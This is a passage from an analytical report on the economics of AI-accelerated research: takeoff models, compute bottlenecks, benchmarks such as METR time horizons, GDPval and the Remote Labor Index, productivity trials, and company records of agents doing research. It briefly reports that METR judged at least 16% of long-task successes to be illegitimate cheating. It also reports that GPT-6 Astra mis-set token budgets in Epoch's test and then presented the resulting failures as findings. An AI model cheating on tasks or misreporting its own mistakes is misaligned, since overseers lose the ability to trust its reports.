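| Training language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | | Eth and Davidson |

Counting papers misses research that spills over from one field to another. For example, transformers rely on residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. Counting only the work inside AI companies misses academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

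Ho and Whitfill also try the second approach, with OpenAI's growth since late 2022. In natural logarithms, its compute grew by about 1.3 a year, its staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

The same paper therefore estimates r for language models at 1.9 or 0.96, depending on how it measures effort. Eth and Davidson settle on a range of 1 to 4, because most efficiency figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical progress happened while researchers were getting more chips every year. These figures make acceleration plausible but can't show that r is above 1.

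### Davidson's takeoff model

The number of chips will keep growing after AI starts doing research, and AI will take over research tasks gradually. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy models this whole transition. It estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably put the AI to work within a year.

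The model measures the distance between these points in effective compute:

effective compute of the largest run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. If people alone did the research, effective compute would grow about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years.

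A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks lengthens this to 12 years. Letting AI automate part of software research, chip design and the wider economy then shortens it to five. Davidson also ran the simulation many times with different inputs, which gave a median of about three years and an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median is below five years partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work.

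Davidson's median estimate is that AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 FLOP to train with 2020 methods, which puts the requirement for AI that can do 20% of those tasks at about 10^32. A run of 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods is about a hundredth of the smaller figure. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, the same run with 2031 methods would be equivalent to 2 × 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is about four-fifths of the way from 10^32 to 10^36 on a logarithmic scale.

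The three-year median deserves little confidence, because it depends on a gap that nobody has measured. The model also leaves out shortages of data and delays in training and deployment. The comparison between 12 years and five is more useful, because it shows how much partial automation could matter long before AI can do a researcher's whole job.

### Acceleration on fixed chips

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI became able to do all AI research on the same day that the supply of chips stopped growing. Research effort could jump sharply at first, because the hardware for a 10^30 FLOP run could support about 17 million copies of the AI for a year. Even if each copy had to think a thousand times as long as an expert to do the same work, together they would equal 17,000 experts. Eth and Davidson guess that the time for software efficiency to double would fall from about six months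 to one or two months. After that, r would determine whether later doublings came faster or slower.

Even with plenty of ideas, a company that needs nine months to train each model can't produce a better one every week. But if software became 30 times as efficient, the company could get the same result in nine days. Or it could cut the run to three months and train the model with ten times as much effective compute. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an acceleration but not prevent it.

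In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that many of the inputs were guesses, including several from just five employees of AI companies, and worried that the formal presentation would make them look like evidence. That is a fair criticism of the percentages, but it does not refute the idea that AI could speed up AI research by improving software.

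*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, used a simpler calculation. It started with guesses of how long people would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI, then divided those times by the speedup from AI. The scenario assumed a speedup of 5 once AI could code better than the best engineers, and 25 once it could outdo the best AI researchers. At a speedup of 25, two years of human progress would take about a month.

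Their revised model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, gives chips a larger role. Coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments a company can run. "Research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much the company learns from each. Progress can therefore keep accelerating after the number of experiments stops growing, if taste improves quickly enough. They also moved their forecast for the full automation of coding several years later, mainly because they now expected less help from AI before that point.

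Models that count researchers in a single unit also wrongly imply that enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, by the same logic, some number of first-year students would do better AI research than a leading scientist. To avoid this, Tadepalli's model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from its efficiency at those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research. If only the share grows, the same computing power has to cover more tasks. Research accelerates on a fixed stock of chips only if returns on both are above 1.

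Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the share of tasks. The second figure comes from tests by METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI can complete. Each time that length doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the work that still needed people. The calculation assumes that METR's 96 tasks are representative of AI research. If real research involves more very long projects, people would be needed for longer. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but the 49% is not a probability of acceleration, because the simulations sample from the range of published evidence. The simulations also leave out the chips that researchers need for experiments.

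Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, test whether the loop is already sustaining itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Tenfold more training compute raises the score by about 15 points, and they assume tenfold better software does the same. If r is 1, each point must raise research effort by about 15% to keep the loop going, which compounds to tenfold over 15 points.

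For comparison, Anthropic's staff reported that models scoring 16 points higher than those of early 2025 made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, so 15 points would raise research effort only 3.7-fold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger. Their result depends heavily on r. With Ho and Whitfill's value of 1.9, the threshold would fall to about 8% per point, just below the reported gain.

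### Why chips could stop the loop

The main objection to a software-only acceleration is that researchers can rarely tell whether an idea works by thinking about it. They have to train models and compare the results, which takes chips. If a company doubles its AI researchers but not its chips, each researcher can run only half as many experiments. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others. Once the number of experiments limits progress, more thinking adds little, so better software no longer speeds up research much.

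Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model like GPT-3, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AIs doing research could find bugs before a run starts, end failing runs early, and concentrate on work that needs few chips, such as improving the tools around a model.

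But cheaper experiments help less if the scale that matters keeps rising. When a company uses better algorithms to build a more capable model on the same chips, an experiment close to the scale of that model still takes as many chips as before. The number of such experiments therefore stays the same however efficient the software becomes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how much depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and thinking:

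- Above 1, thinking can replace compute, and progress accelerates on fixed chips if r is above 1.
- At exactly 1, progress accelerates only if r multiplied by labour's share of research spending is above 1. If compute takes two-thirds of the spending, r has to exceed 3.
- Below 1, progress accelerates indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

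Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more compute per researcher, the two are good substitutes. Comparing the change in relative prices with the change in compute per researcher gave an elasticity of 2.58.

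Their other specification counts the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as compute got cheaper. Under this specification, the estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. A software-only acceleration therefore looks quite possible under the first specification and nearly impossible under this one, although both use the same data.

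With only 27 yearly observations, the data are too limited to show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. When they also control for training compute, the compute figures cancel out, and the estimate of −0.10 reflects only how the number of employees varied with wages and chip prices. According to a later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, not the quarter that Whitfill and Wu's ratio implies. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the estimates if the true ratio were the same for every company and year, but nobody knows whether it was.

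Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest algorithmic gains depend on scale, which gives the objection some support. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this work implies that the efficiency of basic training improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scales. Over six years, those rates compound to 11-fold and 244-fold gains. Some apparent software progress may therefore come from bigger computers. If fixed hardware slowed progress from the faster rate to the slower one, an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.5.

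That is probably too pessimistic for a leading company, whose fixed stock of chips would still be enormous. The company could keep looking for ideas that work at that scale, at least until it had found the easy ones. The evidence gives more reason to doubt that small experiments could reliably find the best methods for large models.

### An experiment on labour and compute

An AI company could test the compute objection by randomly giving some research teams more AI labour, some more experimental compute and some more of both. Each team would try to reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. The company would then use the best methods in a much larger training run to see whether the gains held up.

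The differences in labour would have to be large. If compute starts at two-thirds of research spending and stays fixed, extra labour multiplies effective research effort as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 2.58 | 1.30 | 3.2 | 20 |

Doubling the labour gives almost the same result in every row, so even a careful trial might not distinguish between them. With a hundred times the labour, the results differ more than tenfold. No company could hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could run a hundred times as many copies of a model. The teams would also need enough time to change how they work, because they might not see at first how to do research with fewer chips.

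As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Going by the table, the answers would probably reveal little, since managers are unlikely to be able to tell a gain of 20% from one of 30%. Only a few companies could run the full trial, because testing methods at the largest scale requires enough chips to train a leading model.

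### Research automation or broad automation

Even if AI greatly speeds up AI research, that might not be how it first changes the economy. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that people overrate research as a source of growth, because much of past growth came from investment in machines and buildings and from firms getting better at what they already did. They also think that an AI able to do all of a researcher's job would have the skills to do most other jobs, and that by then AI would already be changing ordinary work on a large scale.

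How much research contributed in the past is weak evidence about this case, because research effort has usually grown by a few percent a year and the models above deal with hundredfold growth in a few months. AI research may also be easier to automate than most work. People do it on computers, programs can check many of the results, and the companies that build AI systems can use them in their own research immediately. Davidson's model assumes a modest advantage of this kind.

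Erdil and Barnett have a stronger case on the size of the economic effects. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that most jobs require. AI might improve rapidly at tasks with checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics, while a lack of data holds it back elsewhere. Even within AI research, the gains might come in a short burst if AI can improve only some parts of training, because the rest would become bottlenecks. And in the growth model of Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold if technology and physical capital stay fixed.

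Broad automation could also relieve the chip shortage that could limit the research loop, because the income from AI would pay for larger training runs, as in GATE. By the same arithmetic as earlier, this investment loop could accelerate without help from AI researchers if each point on the Epoch index raised spending on training compute by more than about 15%. It would be slower than a software loop because it requires building chips and power stations.

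Which loop comes first therefore depends largely on how well thinking can replace experiments. If thinking is a poor substitute, AI companies need customers to pay for more chips, and people would see AI spreading through ordinary jobs before AI research sped up. If it is a good substitute, a company might gain more by using its best models for research than by selling them. Ho and Whitfill warn that AI progress could then accelerate rapidly before most of the world knew about it.

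## Controlled tests of AI on paid work

How much of the economy AI can automate depends on how much of a worker's job it can do, and how reliably. Researchers test this in two ways. Some give AI a piece of paid work to do alone and compare the result with a professional's. Others let a randomly chosen group of workers use AI and compare them with the rest. The first kind of test is more relevant to replacing labour, because in most of the randomised trials a person still does or supervises the work. Today's models were trained with far less than 10^30 FLOP, so the scores are mainly useful for showing how far these models are from replacing a worker and how quickly they are improving.

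### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure for METR. The procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, has three steps:

1. Contractors with about five years' experience attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates.
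2. The model attempts each task six times, with tools to work with. Reviewers then look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve for the chance of success at each task length, and reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score all of them. A 12-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person.

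The curve has this form, where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / 50% horizon)^b)

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the best public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. Those two points give b = 2/3, which fixes the rest of the curve:

| Task length for a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
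| --- | --- |
| 44 seconds | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 90% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 31% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 15% |

Only the rows for 1.5 and 12 hours come from METR's estimates. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. Still, the table shows how lenient the 50% standard is, since a model with a 12-hour horizon may fail one in ten tasks that take a person half an hour.

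From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, finds a doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Metavert gives at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

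If the early 2026 figures keep doubling every 131 days, the 50% horizon will reach a working month in the summer of 2027, and the 80% horizon in the summer of 2028. That is somewhat earlier than Redwood Research's extrapolation from 2025, which used a slower trend.

The measure becomes unreliable for long tasks, which matter most for replacing workers. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those. The estimate for Opus 4.6 ranges from 5 to 66 hours, and METR warns against relying on any figure above 16 hours. Cheating is also harder to rule out on long tasks. Metavert reports that METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

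METR's time horizons also depend on which tasks it uses. When METR changed its set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth may have been easier to achieve than it looked on METR's chart.

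METR updated its tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new set, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models remain weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

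Even an accurate one-month horizon would not mean that AI could do a month of somebody's job. METR's contractors start with no knowledge of the project, like a new hire, but an employee who knows the code might finish much sooner. The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and no colleagues to consult.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with records of real tasks inside AI companies. Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than the benchmark trend implies. Part of this gap comes from timing different people, since an expert in a field can be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. If that accounts for a factor of ten, messier work could plausibly explain the remaining three- or fourfold gap.

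### How small errors limit long tasks

As in the earlier example, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step and can't recover from mistakes finishes only 37% of jobs with 100 steps. Small differences in reliability per step make a huge difference over a long job:

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps it can complete with 50% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
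| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of job an agent can complete. Steady improvements in reliability could therefore produce the rapid growth in time horizons, even if models gained little new knowledge. This fits METR's observation in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

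Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple version of this model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon. According to Metavert, the real 80% horizons are only a tenth to a quarter of the 50% ones, so random slips can't be the whole explanation.

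Some tasks are also beyond a given model. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks close to its time horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer can learn which tasks to hand over if the failures are concentrated in certain kinds of task, but would have to check everything if they were spread evenly.

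Real agents can also notice and correct mistakes, but their attempts to do so don't always improve their work. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely for models that did not reason before answering. A reasoning model, Qwen3, stayed fairly accurate through 100 turns. In other tests, models asked to reconsider their answers sometimes replaced correct ones with wrong ones.

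### Office tasks and freelance projects

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, covers much more of the economy than software. Professionals in 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, turned pieces of their own work into tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. For each task, a professional and a model each produce the deliverable, and other people from that occupation compare the two without knowing which is which. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

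In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 48%. OpenAI reported 85% for GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. By this measure, the best models now usually match or beat experienced professionals on well-specified office tasks.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a very different impression. It tests AI on 240 complete freelance projects, including product designs, architectural plans, animations and data analysis. On average, the freelancers took 29 hours and charged $632 per project, though half the projects took less than 12 hours. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good.

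The best agent in 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects (six). By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% (38 projects), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that gain came from a better set-up. The newer agents could use more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out. Including this help is fair because an employer could provide it too, but the model alone does not account for the sixfold gain.

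Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. If it had spent the full budget every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950 (150 / 0.158), which is more than the average freelancer charged. That excludes the cost of paying a person to find out which projects were acceptable.

Comparing the same models on both tests shows how large the difference is:

| Model | GDPval (wins or ties) | Remote Labor Index (acceptable projects) |
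| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 6.3% |

The kind of work probably matters more than the length of the projects. GDPval deliverables are mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides, which models can produce by writing text or code. Many freelance projects require an agent to use design software, look at the result and adjust it, so a model that can write a good report about a building may still be unable to draw it. Length doesn't seem to be the main reason, because models do no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that took people longer. A single time horizon therefore cannot describe their performance on the index.

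Projects with several connected files also give the agent more ways to fail. In one, a client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Somebody who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work. An automated judge made this kind of error often enough that it accepted GPT-5.5's work on 17.9% of projects, nearly three times the rate of human evaluators.

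The obstacle may be shrinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating computer software, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models might therefore do considerably better than Fable 5 on freelance projects.

### What score a replacement would need

An AI as good as a professional would not score 100% on either of these tests. If two equally skilled people do the same task, each should win half of the comparisons that are not ties:

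chance of winning or tying = (1 + chance of a tie) / 2

If 20% of comparisons are ties, a second professional would win or tie 60% of them. GPT-5.5 scores well above that on GDPval, yet businesses have not replaced most of the people in the 44 occupations it covers. Matching professionals on separate, well-specified tasks is therefore not enough to replace a worker.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, make much the same point about GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar test called APEX-Agents. They expect AI that scores higher on these tests to be more useful in practice, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could do a whole job. In GDPval, somebody has already decided what needs doing and gathered the files, whereas an employee often has to do both and adapt when a manager changes the request halfway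 through.

Two newer tests restore some of this context. AA-Briefcase consists of 91 tasks from projects lasting several weeks, with the relevant facts scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5 scored highest but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models missed whole files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details they could find only by combining several sources.

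Epoch AI also tested models on its own employees' work, including planning research and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored the results against the standards they expect of staff, where 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and a person still had to fix their work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models.

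The evaluation originally included a task to make basic charts, but Epoch removed it because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step. AI may often replace work this way, one task at a time, with little visible effect on a job until AI can do nearly all of it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test with six models in November, and none met the employee standard.

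The expected scores in this table are rough judgements, and a system would probably have to reach all of them together:

| Test | Latest score | Expected of a system that could replace most remote workers | What the test leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR time horizon | 50% success at 16 hours or more | At least 80% at a month, in many professions | Work outside software, knowledge of the employer, unclear goals |
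| GDPval | 85% | About 60% or more in every occupation | Deciding what to do, changing requests |
| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% | About 60% or more | Conversations with clients, teamwork |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | 65% of requirements | 100% on nearly every task | Other employers, months of continuous work |

None of these tests involves physical work, so even if an AI got perfect scores, people could keep most of the jobs that can't be done remotely. The tests also leave out accountability. A company can dismiss an accountant who hides a mistake, and a client can sue the firm. Whoever deploys an AI has to bear the risk of its mistakes or pay someone else to bear it. One disastrous error in a thousand tasks would barely affect a test score, but it could make the AI more expensive than the person.

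### Trials that give people AI at random

An AI that fails too often to replace someone can still save them time. If a worker lets it try first, checks the result and redoes the task when it has failed:

expected time = time to check + (chance of failure × time to do the task)

If a task takes a person eight hours to do and one hour to check, using an AI that succeeds 16% of the time reduces the expected total only to 7.7 hours. A 50% success rate reduces it to 5 hours, and a 95% rate to 1.4 hours, including the hour of checking. This assumes the worker always recognises a failure.

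METR's trial in early 2025 suggests that such savings don't always occur in practice. Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI, which usually meant a code editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was allowed, tasks took 19% longer (95% interval: 2% to 39%).

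The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. So workers can believe AI is saving them time when it is slowing them down. The slowdown applies less widely, because these developers knew their code unusually well and had high standards for it, so the AI had little to add and many chances to make mistakes.

METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result clearly differs from zero. Both probably understate the benefit, because the trial lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50%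 of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason.

Larger trials in companies have found gains. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm. Access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of tasks developers completed by 26%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. The assistant only suggested code as people typed, so the result is weak evidence of how agents that write whole programs would affect output.

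Gains on writing tasks appeared earlier and were larger. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases and reports. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and their work scored 18% higher. But the tasks needed little knowledge of a particular employer, and writing is only part of most jobs. If a person spends a fifth of the week writing, cutting that time by 40% frees only 8% of the week.

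People can also rely on AI when they shouldn't. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), gave 758 management consultants realistic assignments. On work that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better results. On a task designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The formula above overstates the protection from human review when the reviewer finds the AI's mistake convincing.

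A later trial by some of the same researchers, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), comes closer to testing whether AI can replace a colleague. In it, 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas, working alone or in pairs, with or without AI. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. However, the participants worked on the ideas for only a day and did not have to turn them into products, so the trial doesn't show that the company could halve its teams.

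Gains of this size would matter, but they wouldn't amount to an industrial revolution. If everyone in the nearly 40% of US jobs that people can do remotely became 26% more productive, and everything else adjusted smoothly, output would rise by about 10%. Spread over ten years, this one-off gain would add about 1 percentage point to annual growth. But most of these trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and a person always did the final work, so they can't show what would happen once that person was no longer necessary.

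Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel tested an AI that interviewed job applicants on its own in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). About 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines were interviewed by either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. The AI's interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work, and 17% more people still employed a month later. This is strong evidence that AI can take over a substantial, repetitive part of a job and do it better than the people who did it before.

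## Tests and company records of AI doing AI research

AI research is the only kind of paid work whose automation could speed up AI progress. Researchers have tested models on pieces of this work, and in 2026 the leading AI companies began to publish records of how much of their own research the models do. These records are more direct evidence of automation than the tests, but the companies choose what to release.

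### Tests on research tasks

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, gives an AI agent and a human expert the same research problem, hardware and amount of time. In one of its seven problems, they try to make a program run faster on a graphics chip. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR designed the problems so that most experts could make progress in eight hours.

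In the first results, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, divided into several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents tried ideas very quickly but were worse at building on what they had learned. Models have improved a lot since then, and the best public ones now have a 50% time horizon well beyond eight hours on METR's wider set of tasks. But the experts' lead with more time is a good reason to check how much time a test allows before concluding that AI does research better than people.

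Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, collects several other results in his newsletter (Clark, in *Import AI 455*):

| Test | What the agent has to do | Early score | Later score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Reproduce a paper's results using its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Compete in 75 past data-science competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
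| PostTrainBench | Train a small, raw language model to do better on tests | | 25% to 28% (April 2026) |
| Anthropic's training-speed test | Make a small training program run faster | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) |

A person would need four to eight hours to make the program in the last row four times faster. The test uses a tiny model on an ordinary processor, and the code that trains leading models has far less waste to remove, so the result doesn't make the AI being tested 13 times as good as a researcher. PostTrainBench is a tougher comparison because its human score of 51% comes from the developers' released versions of the same small models, which skilled professional teams made. The agents achieved about half as much improvement as those teams did.

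Programs can score all four tests automatically, which makes the tests similar to the tasks developers train models on. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that such benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice.

Anthropic has also given agents an open research problem, which is how well a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels when some of them are wrong. This stands in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. A strong model trained on weak labels does worse than one trained on correct labels, and a method's score is the share of that gap it closes. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap and a team of Claude agents closed 97%, according to Gaugr's *Anthropic's "When AI Builds Itself" Report Explained* (2026). The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or roughly $22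 an hour.

This experiment is better evidence of research ability than the other tests because nobody knew the answer in advance. But a person chose the problem, gave the agents directions to explore and supplied a score for them to improve. Clark adds that the experiment was small and that its result did not yet carry over to a model in commercial use.

### OpenAI's records

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, it aims to build an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision.

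OpenAI bases its success rates on records of researchers' sessions with coding agents. An AI classifier estimates how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain. In the six months to July, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents succeed without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents that fail at most of the longer tasks without help are still useful, but they are far from being independent researchers.

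Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table adds details from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from a Russian news report, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Work | Success without help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
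| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that serve models | 25% |

The overall success rate can therefore rise without any improvement in the models. Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of task, monitoring and serving code. If monitoring goes from 20% of the delegated tasks to 50%, the average success rate rises from 36% to 52%. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in what people delegate may explain part of its gain. But its researchers have also been delegating longer and more complex tasks, which could hide some of the improvement.

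Use of the agents has grown much faster than their success rate. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the best agents for three months.

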